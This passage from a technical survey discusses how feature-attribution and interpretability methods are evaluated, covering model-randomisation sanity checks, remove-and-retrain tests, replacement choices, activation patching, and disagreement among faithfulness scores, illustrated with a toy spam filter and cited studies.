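The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The method multiplies an average slope by the difference between pixel and baseline, so if a digit is drawn on a black background and the baseline is black, the background gets zero from any network,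 trained or not, and the digit's shape always shows. Someone who looks only at the shape will think the explanation has survived, although the network's evidence for and against the class has been scrambled. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients after the first randomisation step.

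### Does the task decide the result?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that similar heatmaps don't always mean the method is bad. If an image contains only a digit, a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network may respond to it too because there is nothing else to respond to. The correct heatmaps for the two networks could then be alike. Similarly, in the toy filter, leave-one-out gives both words 0 whatever the coefficient of max(x1, x2), and 0 is always the correct effect of deleting one word.

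Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on an unusual part of the image. They added a rectangle or a circle to pictures of digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the object from one of two groups. On these tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their heatmaps looked different from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate the methods.

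Their evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps, so it depends on the kind of visual judgement that Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. The objection also doesn't fully explain the original result, because the plain gradient changed on the same photographs and networks where guided backpropagation stayed the same. If the correct heatmap had not changed, the gradient's changes would have been errors, and nobody has shown that they were. Still, the custom tasks show that guided backpropagation sometimes reflects what a network has learned.

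Randomising from the top down also complicates the comparison, and *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises this design. The lower layers keep what they learned until the last steps, so even a perfect method might produce heatmaps similar to the originals. A tester therefore has to decide how much change to expect before concluding that a method has failed.

### Dead salmon and random networks

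In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis. Some regions of its brain seemed to respond to human emotions. The researchers had tested so many regions that some passed by chance, and they had deliberately left out the usual correction for this.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave BERT, an early language model from Google, random parameters and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Several directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, predicted this better than chance. The random network had learned nothing about films, but its activations still depended on the words in the review, so a probe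 could learn from them which words go with praise. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random networks.

Méloux and colleagues propose to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against a stated alternative. The simplest alternative is that a random network would give an equally good result. A researcher computes a score T for the explanation of the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B random networks of the same design, and calculates

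p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

One control test compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 20 random networks. Probes on every BERT layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. With 20 random networks, p can't be lower than 1/21, or 0.048, and it rises to 0.095 if a single random network does as well as BERT. A negative result from so few networks is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing.

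The test is harder to apply to attributions than the paper suggests. The paper proposes that T could be the correlation between the attribution and the measured effects of changing features. But leave-one-out predicts the effects of removing single features perfectly in any network, trained or random. All 20 random networks would therefore tie with the trained one, giving p = 21/21 = 1, and the test would reject an attribution that was exactly right. Correctly describing a random network is not a false discovery, so the control makes more sense for claims that training created something, such as a representation of sentiment.

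Méloux and colleagues call passing this test "a very low bar". More broadly, they propose that researchers specify which questions an explanation must answer about the model, what form it can take and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error. If several are equally good, the task is not identifiable, meaning that the data can't single out one. This can happen with circuits, since several may pass the same test.

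The infidelity score of Yeh and colleagues already fits this scheme, because the evaluator's choice of removals determines which attribution has the lowest error. Méloux and colleagues likewise hold that explanations depend on the user's purpose, but that finding the best one for a given purpose is an objective problem. They also want researchers to report how uncertain each estimate is, which matters whenever an attribution comes from a sample of inputs or removals.

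### Why passing does not certify an attribution

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the cascading test to its own image classifier. The heatmaps changed a great deal, which the paper took to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result doesn't support so strong a claim, because a program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's parameters and drew a heatmap from the numbers would also produce a new heatmap each time the parameters changed.

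Sensible methods can all pass the control test and still disagree. Suppose someone scrambles the toy filter's coefficients, so the score becomes max(x1, x2) + 5·x3. Leave-one-out changes from (0, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 5), and Shapley changes from (2, 2, 2) to (½, ½, 5). Both methods' attributions change with the model, as they should, so the test gives no reason to prefer either method. The choice depends on whether someone wants to predict the effect of one deletion or to account for the full score.

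## Does removing a feature test the model or the damage done by the removal?

An evaluator who removes a feature has to put something in its place, and the result is often unlike anything the model saw in training, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it or a message with words missing. When the score falls, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the strange input.

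The toy spam filter can show how this goes wrong. Suppose it has a fourth input, x4, that records whether there is a gap in the middle of a sentence. No training message had a gap, so training never adjusted the coefficient of x4, which kept its random starting value of −3:

s = 4·max(x1, x2) + 2·x3 − 3·x4

On real messages this filter gives the same scores as before. But when an evaluator blanks out the word "hello" in the middle of a sentence, the score of the usual message falls from 6 to 3. Cutting the link off the end leaves no gap, so the score falls only from 6 to 4. The test therefore ranks a greeting that the filter doesn't use above a link that adds 2 points. The evaluator could subtract the damage if it were the same for every removal, but here it depends on where the feature was.

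In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed to name the object was still there, although the original network could no longer use it.

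### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues concluded that evaluators should retrain the model after removing features. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has five steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked fraction of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
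4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat this for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, with five networks each time.

A steeper fall in accuracy means a better attribution. In the spam filter, retraining on messages with random gaps would pull the coefficient of x4 towards 0, because the gaps would be unrelated to whether a message was spam.

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation had all appeared to work when the model wasn't retrained. With retraining, they did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and often did worse, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Averaging noisy gradients, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. But squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance as VarGrad does, gave results far better than random.

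### Does retraining test the data instead of the model?

Retraining produces a different network from the one the attribution describes. Suppose the original filter uses only "prize", although "winner" occurs in the same messages. A correct attribution gives "prize" all the credit. If an evaluator removes "prize" from every message and retrains, the new filter will use "winner" and be just as accurate, so ROAR will give the correct attribution a bad score.

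Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, left ROAR out of their benchmark because, they argued, it measures which features are informative in the data, while the methods they were testing describe a particular model. They kept the ordinary deletion test but removed at most 15% of the pixels, to limit how strange the images became. *GANMEX* (2020) reports ROAR scores for its own method, but it also describes them as more of an indicator of the key features in the dataset.

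Hooker and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been redundant, in which case it should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is removed.

Their own artificial example shows why the difference between data and model matters. They generated 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features according to what they call the worst possible ranking, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they began removing the informative features, which they took as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features shared a noise term. A least-squares model will generally use the 12 uninformative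 features to subtract this noise from the other 4, as in the earlier example of the two microphones. The original model therefore depended on those 12 features, and the early fall in accuracy was at least partly a correct measurement of that dependence. Retraining showed that a different model could predict the label accurately without them.

A drop in accuracy after retraining isn't good evidence about the original model either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs, neither of which uses the classifier. One removes random scattered pixels and the other removes a single random rectangle. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

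| Share of the image removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

By ROAR's standard, a random rectangle is a much better explanation than randomly scattered pixels, because a retrained network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't reconstruct a bird that the rectangle covers.

Song and colleagues also blurred real attribution maps before running ROAR. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it can't add information about the model. This result is weaker evidence of a bias than the rectangles are, because blurring may also average out noise in a map, so that its highest-ranked pixels match the model better.

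They prove that an attribution method can get a good ROAR score without using any information about the model. In a concrete version of their example, the data are two random bits and the label equals the first. One network uses the first bit, and a badly trained one uses the second. An attribution that correctly identifies the second bit for the badly trained network scores poorly, because a network retrained without that bit can still predict every label from the first. An attribution that picks the first bit for every network gets a perfect score, because removing that bit reduces retrained accuracy to chance, whichever bit the original network used.

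### The sign issue

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) accepts that the model needs to adapt to altered inputs but argues that ROAR removes the wrong features. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so those with large negative scores stay in the image. These features count against the class, but they can still be very informative.

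Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of kites and 100 of eagles, and a hooked beak is visible in 40 of the kites and 80 of the eagles. The classifier uses a visible beak as evidence for "eagle" and against "kite". ROAR removes the strongest positive evidence from each photograph, so it removes the beaks from the eagles and leaves them on the kites. Before the removal, a third of the photographs with a visible beak showed kites. Now all of them do, and a retrained network can use the beak to recognise 40 kites with certainty. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the attribution a low score even though the attribution described the original classifier correctly.

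Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue. They offer a proof that removal makes such shared features more informative, but the proof uses an approximation and assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class.

Negative scores can even fall on features that support the class. Classifiers usually convert their raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two classes, and a feature raises the raw score for "kite" from 2 to 3 and the one for "eagle" from 2 to 4. The probability of "kite" then falls from 50% to 27%, so an attribution for that probability will be negative. As a result, ROAR can leave pixels on the object itself in place.

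Hooker and colleagues' results give this account some support. When they squared the scores of the three basic methods, which removes the signs, the methods went from doing worse than the random ranking to doing slightly better. But the gain was small, so signs can't be the main reason squared SmoothGrad did so well.

The revised procedure removes the lowest-ranked features and keeps the highest, so a good attribution should leave accuracy high. Cai and colleagues also replace full retraining with fine-tuning. In the fastest version, they freeze all of the original network except its last layer and train that layer on a tenth of the images, which is about 100 times faster than retraining. Freezing the other layers also keeps the test closer to the original model. A companion test removes the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, so a good attribution should make accuracy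 fall. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves, and a larger area is better.

| Data and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| STL-10, EfficientNet | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

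When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels from images in the three smaller datasets, all three methods again scored worse than random under ROAR. Integrated gradients ranked first in every version that kept the top features. Cai and colleagues count this in favour of the new procedure because theory led them to expect that order.

That argument is close to circular, because people run these tests to find out whether the methods with the best theory describe real networks well. Integrated gradients also had an advantage, because the evaluators filled the removed pixels with the baseline the method uses.

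The result for Swin, a transformer, is more reassuring. If the test merely favoured integrated gradients, it should have done so there too. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the method's straight path. For example, if f = (x1 − x2)², with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), both partial derivatives are zero along the whole path, so both features get an attribution of zero. A version of the method that averages over noisy copies of the input scored about 30 on both ImageNet networks.

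Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top features, and found that this barely distinguished the methods. The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues in an appendix that they had mixed signed and unsigned scores, and that this made ROAR look better at distinguishing methods than it is.

### Alternatives to full retraining

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a different flaw in retraining. The shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If an explanation removes "prize" only from spam, every gap marks a spam message, and a retrained filter will give x4 a positive coefficient. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which show where pixels are missing but not the pixels' values. It classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images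 correctly, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

This leakage also affects tests that keep the top features. In these tests, high accuracy counts in an attribution's favour, so a method whose masks trace the object's outline could score well even if the classifier never used the outline.

Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), changes the replacement value to make the gaps hard to find. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together.

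With this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of eight attribution methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.15 when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts the computing time by about 99%.

ROAD assumes that neighbouring pixels can predict a missing one well, which is reasonable for photographs but not for a table of loan applications. But the more accurate the prediction, the less information the evaluator removes. If the classifier relies on a stripe and the evaluator removes every other pixel of it, filling in the missing pixels will largely restore it. ROAD also shares ROAR's sensitivity to blurring, which improved the average score in 78 of Song and colleagues' 81 comparisons.

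Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, change the model instead of the values that replace removed features. They fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that it learns to handle gaps. The gaps don't depend on any explanation, so they can't reveal the class during training, and the same copy can be used to test every method. In the test, the evaluator removes a random part of the features that an explanation identifies as important, but never more than was missing in training.

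The F-Fidelity paper tested the evaluation methods by replacing more and more of an attribution with noise, which gave six versions with a presumed order from best to worst. For GradCAM heatmaps on CIFAR-100, a perfect test that removes the top features would have a correlation of −1 with this order. F-Fidelity had −0.60, ordinary removal 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so ROAR ranked the six versions in almost exactly the reverse of the presumed order. On a second image dataset, F-Fidelity reached −1 and ROAR had 0.63.

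When Zheng and colleagues kept the top features instead, all the tests they compared got the overall order right on both image datasets. This supports Cai and colleagues' decision to keep features, at least for images. When they kept the top features on sensor data from boilers, the correlation was only 0.22 for ordinary removal and 0.36 for ROAR, compared with 0.86 for F-Fidelity (1 would be perfect).

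The check assumes that noise makes an attribution worse, which is true only if the attribution was good to begin with. F-Fidelity itself assumes that the fine-tuned copy relies on the same features as the original. That assumption is more plausible than it would be for a network trained from scratch, but fine-tuning could still make the copy rely on a backup feature that the original didn't use.

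### Why no replacement is neutral

An evaluator can also avoid blanks by replacing a feature with values from real data, as QII does. As with Shapley values, the evaluator must then choose whether the new values ignore the other features or fit them. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) calls the first option "true to the model" and the second "true to the data".

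Suppose every message that contains "prize" and "winner" also has a link. If the evaluator removes the link and draws a replacement value that fits the rest of the message, the link always comes back, so its measured importance is 0 even though the filter gives it 2 points. If the evaluator ignores the words when drawing the value, the result is sometimes a message with both words and no link, a combination that no real message has. When features are this strongly correlated, the evaluator can keep the inputs realistic or isolate the feature's effect, but not both.

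Researchers who study circuits in language models must make the same choice for everything outside the circuit. The original toy filter, s = 4z + 2·x3, shows how much this choice can matter. Message A has both words and a link, and message B has only a link. Suppose z averages 0.25 over all messages and x3 averages 0.5. The table shows the share of A's score that each one-part circuit preserves, calculated with the earlier formula.

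| Value put in place of the other parts | Score with everything replaced | Circuit with only z | Circuit with only the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Average over all messages | 2 | 75% | 25% |
| Value from message B | 2 | 100% | 0% |

The shares differ because each row compares message A with a different thing. B also has a link, so the link explains none of the difference between A and B. Strangeness has no effect, because the score is a plain sum that responds to every value in the same way. A score that changes with the replacement value is therefore not necessarily a sign of damage.

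*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found this sensitivity in a well-known circuit for completing sentences in which one person gives something to another. Replacing the components outside the circuit with activations from other individual prompts gave lower faithfulness scores than replacing them with activations averaged over prompts. The difference was statistically clear when the researchers replaced whole components, but not when they replaced only the connections between them. The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average. The paper warns that different choices might have led researchers to a different circuit, and so to a different account of how the model does the task.

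### Patching that wakes a dormant pathway

Patching can be misleading even when it uses values from real inputs. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that replacing only part of an activation, along one or a few directions, can change the output as if a feature had changed, while working through a pathway that is normally dormant.

To see how, suppose the filter stores its information in three units. Unit u1 records whether a suspicious word occurs, but later layers ignore it. Unit u2 is 0 on every message, although later layers would multiply it by 8. Unit u3 also records the word, and it does the real work:

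s = 0·u1 + 8·u2 + 4·u3 + 2·x3

Message B has u1 = u2 = u3 = 0 and a score of 2. Message A has u1 = 1, u2 = 0, u3 = 1 and a score of 6. A researcher patches B with A's value along the direction that weights u1 and u2 equally. A and B differ along this direction only because of u1, but the patch changes both u1 and u2, from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). The score rises by 8 × 0.5 = 4, from 2 to 6, which matches A's score.

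The researcher may wrongly conclude that the filter stores the suspicious word along this direction. In fact, u1 has no effect on the score, u2 never varies on real messages, and the patch did not change u3. Because u2 = 0.5 never occurs in ordinary use, this is another off-distribution input, this time inside the network.

Makelov and colleagues want more evidence before anyone calls a patched direction faithful, but they don't conclude that subspace patching is unfit for interpretability. Wu and colleagues disputed their argument in a 2024 reply. Networks can spread a feature over several units, so a direction that mixes units isn't suspicious in itself. In the example, patching u1 or u2 alone changes nothing, but the same can be true of two units that back each other up. A better reason to doubt the direction is that u2 is always 0 on real messages, because a unit that never varies can't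 carry information about which words occur.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

An evaluator can compare a fall in score with the fall from a matched control, which removes the same number of low-ranked features in the same shape. Blanking any other filler word in the middle of a sentence also lowers the spam filter's score by 3, which shows that removing "hello" had no special effect. The shape has to match, as Song and colleagues' rectangles show. The control also shows when a test can't distinguish good attributions from random ones. Once random removal has reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy to 0.5%, no attribution can lower it noticeably further.

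Replacing a feature with a natural alternative, where one exists, is a more direct test. If the evaluator changes "hello" to "hi", the message has no gap and the score stays at 6, so the earlier fall must have come from the gap. If a real message without the link also scores 2 points lower than an otherwise identical message with it, the filter was using the link.

When nobody can write a natural substitute for a feature, the evaluator can fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random gaps, as Zheng and colleagues do, and then repeat the removal. If removing the feature still lowers the copy's output, the drop is probably due to lost evidence. A drop that disappears is harder to interpret, because the copy may have stopped reacting to gaps or may have learned to use a backup feature. To help tell which happened, researchers can fine-tune a model with a planted mechanism and check whether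 it still relies on the planted feature.

An evaluator can test a patch inside a network by checking whether each unit's patched value falls within the range that ordinary inputs produce, and whether removing the direction from ordinary inputs changes the output. In the three-unit filter, both checks expose the problem with the patch from A to B if the evaluator looks at u2 separately. But removing the mixed direction from message A moves u2 from 0 to −0.5 and lowers the score by 4, so an evaluator who looked only at the output would be misled again.

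## What follows when influence scores disagree?

Even with a harmless way to remove features, an evaluator must choose a score, and different scores often favour different explanations of the same output. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) give the example of a line from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", which a classifier labelled positive. Four attribution methods explained the label. On sufficiency, which keeps only the top-ranked words, deleting one word at a time scored best and LIME worst. These two swapped places on a score that counts how many words must be removed, most important first, before the label changes.

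### Testing the scores themselves

Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. They cannot directly measure a patient's true level of anxiety, so they check whether a test at least gives consistent results. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) calls this reliability and describes it as necessary for a test to measure what it is meant to measure. Reliability is not enough, because a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is also consistent.

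Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to scores for heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. The 2019 preprint describes three checks. The first treats each image as a rater and tests whether the attribution methods rank in the same order on different images. The second tests whether the results for different attribution methods agree across images. The third tests whether two scores meant to measure the same thing give similar results for the same method.

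Tomsett and colleagues found that papers calculated the scores differently, and that these differences could significantly change the result. They also found that the scores could be statistically unreliable, so that a ranking of methods based on them "can be untrustworthy". A score may rank methods differently from one image to the next without being faulty, since one method may really be better on some images and another on others. But a ranking averaged over a few images could then easily change as more are added.

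Gevaert and colleagues extended this work to eight image datasets and more than a dozen attribution methods, using 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Most pairs of scores correlated fairly weakly. On ImageNet, versions of one score that differed only in what replaced the removed pixels had correlations between 0.54 and 0.92. Gevaert and colleagues call such versions largely redundant. That description seems too strong for a correlation of 0.54, but the choice of score evidently mattered more than the choice of replacement.

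They measured consistency across images with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

An influence score's consistency can be measured by how closely its rankings of attribution methods agree across images. This measure is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Most scores had low consistency, and the most consistent scores on one dataset were often not the most consistent on another.

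Which method scored better also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP is related to DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, but takes more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of images by most scores. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT beat DeepSHAP on a majority of images by almost every score. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise people to compute the scores on their own data instead of relying on published rankings.

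Some of the disagreement followed a pattern, with coarse heatmaps such as GradCAM's tending to do best on impact coverage and fine-grained ones doing better on deletion. Impact coverage measures how well an attribution's top pixels overlap with a small patch that changes the classifier's answer when pasted into a photograph. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the network may react to only a few pixels of the patch. A heatmap that marked only those pixels would have a low overlap, even though removing them might be enough to undo the patch's effect.

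### Can a score tell a real explanation from a random one?

Chan and colleagues tried to find out which scores can be trusted. They generated pairs of explanations, one from a real attribution method and one made of random numbers, and measured how often the real one did better on each score, a rate they call diagnosticity. They used three text datasets and two classifiers, one based on BERT and the other a smaller convolutional network (CNN), with 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. The table gives the averages over the datasets.

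| Score | Prefers the real explanation, BERT | Prefers the real explanation, CNN | Average runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does removing the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Share of words removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Correlation with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
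| Correlation with the probability as words accumulate | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |

The top-word score's 8.1% is low mostly because a tie counts as a failure. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so the explanation usually ties with the random numbers. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and need few runs.

They acknowledge a paradox in their design, since testing which scores identify the more faithful explanation requires pairs in which they already know the answer. They assume that an explanation computed from the model is very probably more faithful than random numbers, and they prove that the estimate is off by less than ε if this probability is above 1 − ε in every pair. But nobody knows ε, and if it were 0.1, each estimate could be off by almost 10 percentage points, about as much as the spread among the last five scores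 on BERT.

A more practical limitation is that people seldom choose between an attribution and random numbers. They want to know whether to use LIME or integrated gradients, and a score that always ranks attributions above random numbers could still be useless for that choice. The film review is an example, since all four explanations came from real methods. Chan and colleagues suggest repeating the study on simple models such as linear regression, where the correct explanation is known. This would validate an influence score against a planted mechanism.

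### A score whose range depends on the model

Researchers also use influence scores to compare models, for example to argue that a new training method makes a classifier easier to explain. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows that such comparisons can be wrong even when every explanation is correct. The paper examines AOPC, the average drop in a model's output as an evaluator removes features in order of importance.

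Suppose two models each output the sum of their weights for whichever of four words are present. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1 when all the words are present, and in both cases the weights are the correct attribution. Removing the words one at a time, from highest weight to lowest, gives the first model cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, averaging 0.75. The second model's drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, averaging 0.9. The second attribution scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one word.

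The way features combine matters as well. The table shows the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal can get.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 for word 1 or 2, plus 0.3 for word 3 or 4 | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 for words 1 and 2 together, plus 0.3 for words 3 and 4 together | 0.65 | 0.925 |

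The worst possible order for the last model gets a higher score than the best possible order for the model above it.

Edin and colleagues found the same problem in trained language models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable score averaged around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They list eleven studies from leading venues that compared scores across models without correcting for this difference.

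Their correction rescales each score to the range that is possible for that model and input:

normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Considering every order of removal, as an exact calculation must, is feasible only for very short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues build the order one word at a time, keeping only the most promising partial orders. This took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Keeping five partial orders was usually enough, but a classifier of news articles needed a thousand, perhaps because its output changed only after several words were removed.

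Normalising often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalising with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For rankings of models, the coefficient ranged from 0.25 to 1 across the datasets and the two versions of the score. If there are no ties, 0.25 means that three in eight pairs of models swapped order. For rankings of attribution methods on the same model, the coefficient was never below 0.81.

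The method rankings are stable partly because normalising can't change their order on a single input. It subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same range. The order can change only when the evaluator averages over many inputs, because normalising gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range of scores. Normalising can also exaggerate small differences. For the toy spam filter, the average drop is either 8/3 or 10/3 points, depending on the feature order, so every feature order gets a normalised score of 0 or 1.

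Normalising therefore corrects a mistake in comparisons between models, but it can't resolve a disagreement between two scores. A normalised score of 1 means that an attribution did as well as possible by one standard, which an evaluator who uses another score may reject.

### Three readings of the disagreement

Shanklin and colleagues use measurement theory to distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. Evaluators may have rival concepts of faithfulness, and so disagree about which facts about a model an explanation has to match. They may share a concept that is too general to test and fill in the details differently, which Shanklin and colleagues call different specifications. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but use procedures that make different errors. Better measurement helps with errors, but if the specifications differ, someone has to decide which one suits the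 purpose.

They argue that different specifications best explain the disagreement, while allowing that more than one source can be at work. To support this, they rewrite eight scores in a common form:

faithfulness = the aggregate, over a set of comparisons, of an assessment of each comparison.

A comparison sets the original input beside an altered one. The assessment turns the model's two outputs into a verdict on the explanation, and the aggregation combines the verdicts. Five of the eight scores show how this works:

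| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted drop, counted against the explanation | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed, all of one size | The predicted drop paired with the actual one | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The selected features removed | Size of the drop | None needed |
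| Sufficiency | Everything else removed | Smallness of the drop | None needed |
| AOPC | The top features removed, in growing sets | Size of the drop | Mean |

In this form, comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in their comparisons. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both differ in what they remove and reward opposite responses.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these scores share a concept of faithfulness, because each checks a claim against the model's outputs. They also conclude that measurement error can't be the main reason the scores disagree, because each rewritten score ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The scores therefore define different quantities.

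Another argument is that an explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and an attribution doesn't come with one. A reader can take the same scores as predictions of how far the output will drop when features are removed, as a ranking, or as a selection of the top few features. Similarly, someone who highlights two words in a message may mean that the prediction depended on them or that those words alone would have been enough to produce it. Requiring explanations to be accurate therefore doesn't determine which claim to test.

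This second argument is more convincing, and the toy spam filter supports it. The filter's formula is fully known and every score can be computed exactly, yet the scores still reverse. Someone who blames measurement error would have to name the quantity that the scores fail to measure, which requires first choosing a specification.

The case against rival concepts is weaker because Shanklin and colleagues partly built its conclusion into their framework. They admit only scores computed from a fixed model's outputs on the original and altered inputs. This excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and any test of how the model computes its output. They themselves mention a possible rival concept, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation runs through it. Because all eight scores use only outputs, they can't show that researchers agree to consider only outputs. They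 limit their conclusion to the kinds of evaluation they studied, and within those limits it seems right.

Some disagreement also comes from measurement error. Edin and colleagues correct for a scale that varies between models, and strange inputs can distort a score even when everyone agrees on what it should measure. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as what replaces a removed feature, can be part of the specification in one setting and a source of error in another.

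Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) had already called faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a study of explanations that highlight part of a text. They distinguish the causal chain that led to the model's decision from the behaviour that people attribute to the model when they see the highlight. If the spam filter highlights "prize", for example, a reader may assume that it picked out the word first and then classified the message by that word alone. The highlight would mislead this reader if the filter had classified the whole message and then chosen a word to display, even if the word did affect the score.

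Jacovi and Goldberg propose that an explanation should accurately describe a causal chain that matches what people take the explanation to mean. Shanklin and colleagues cite this as a close precedent, since both papers make faithfulness depend on what an explanation claims. But a standard based on the causal chain may require evidence that outputs can't provide. Two filters could produce identical outputs for every message even though one selects a word before judging the message and the other selects it afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg's standard would distinguish these filters, but none of the eight influence scores would. Their standard therefore looks like a rival concept of faithfulness, so the precedent also shows why it is hard to exclude the reading that there are rival concepts.

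### Explaining a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on lending, where US law requires explanations. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The requirement is meant to discourage discrimination, since a lender could otherwise hide an illegal reason behind a harmless one. It is also meant to help applicants correct errors and see where they fell short.

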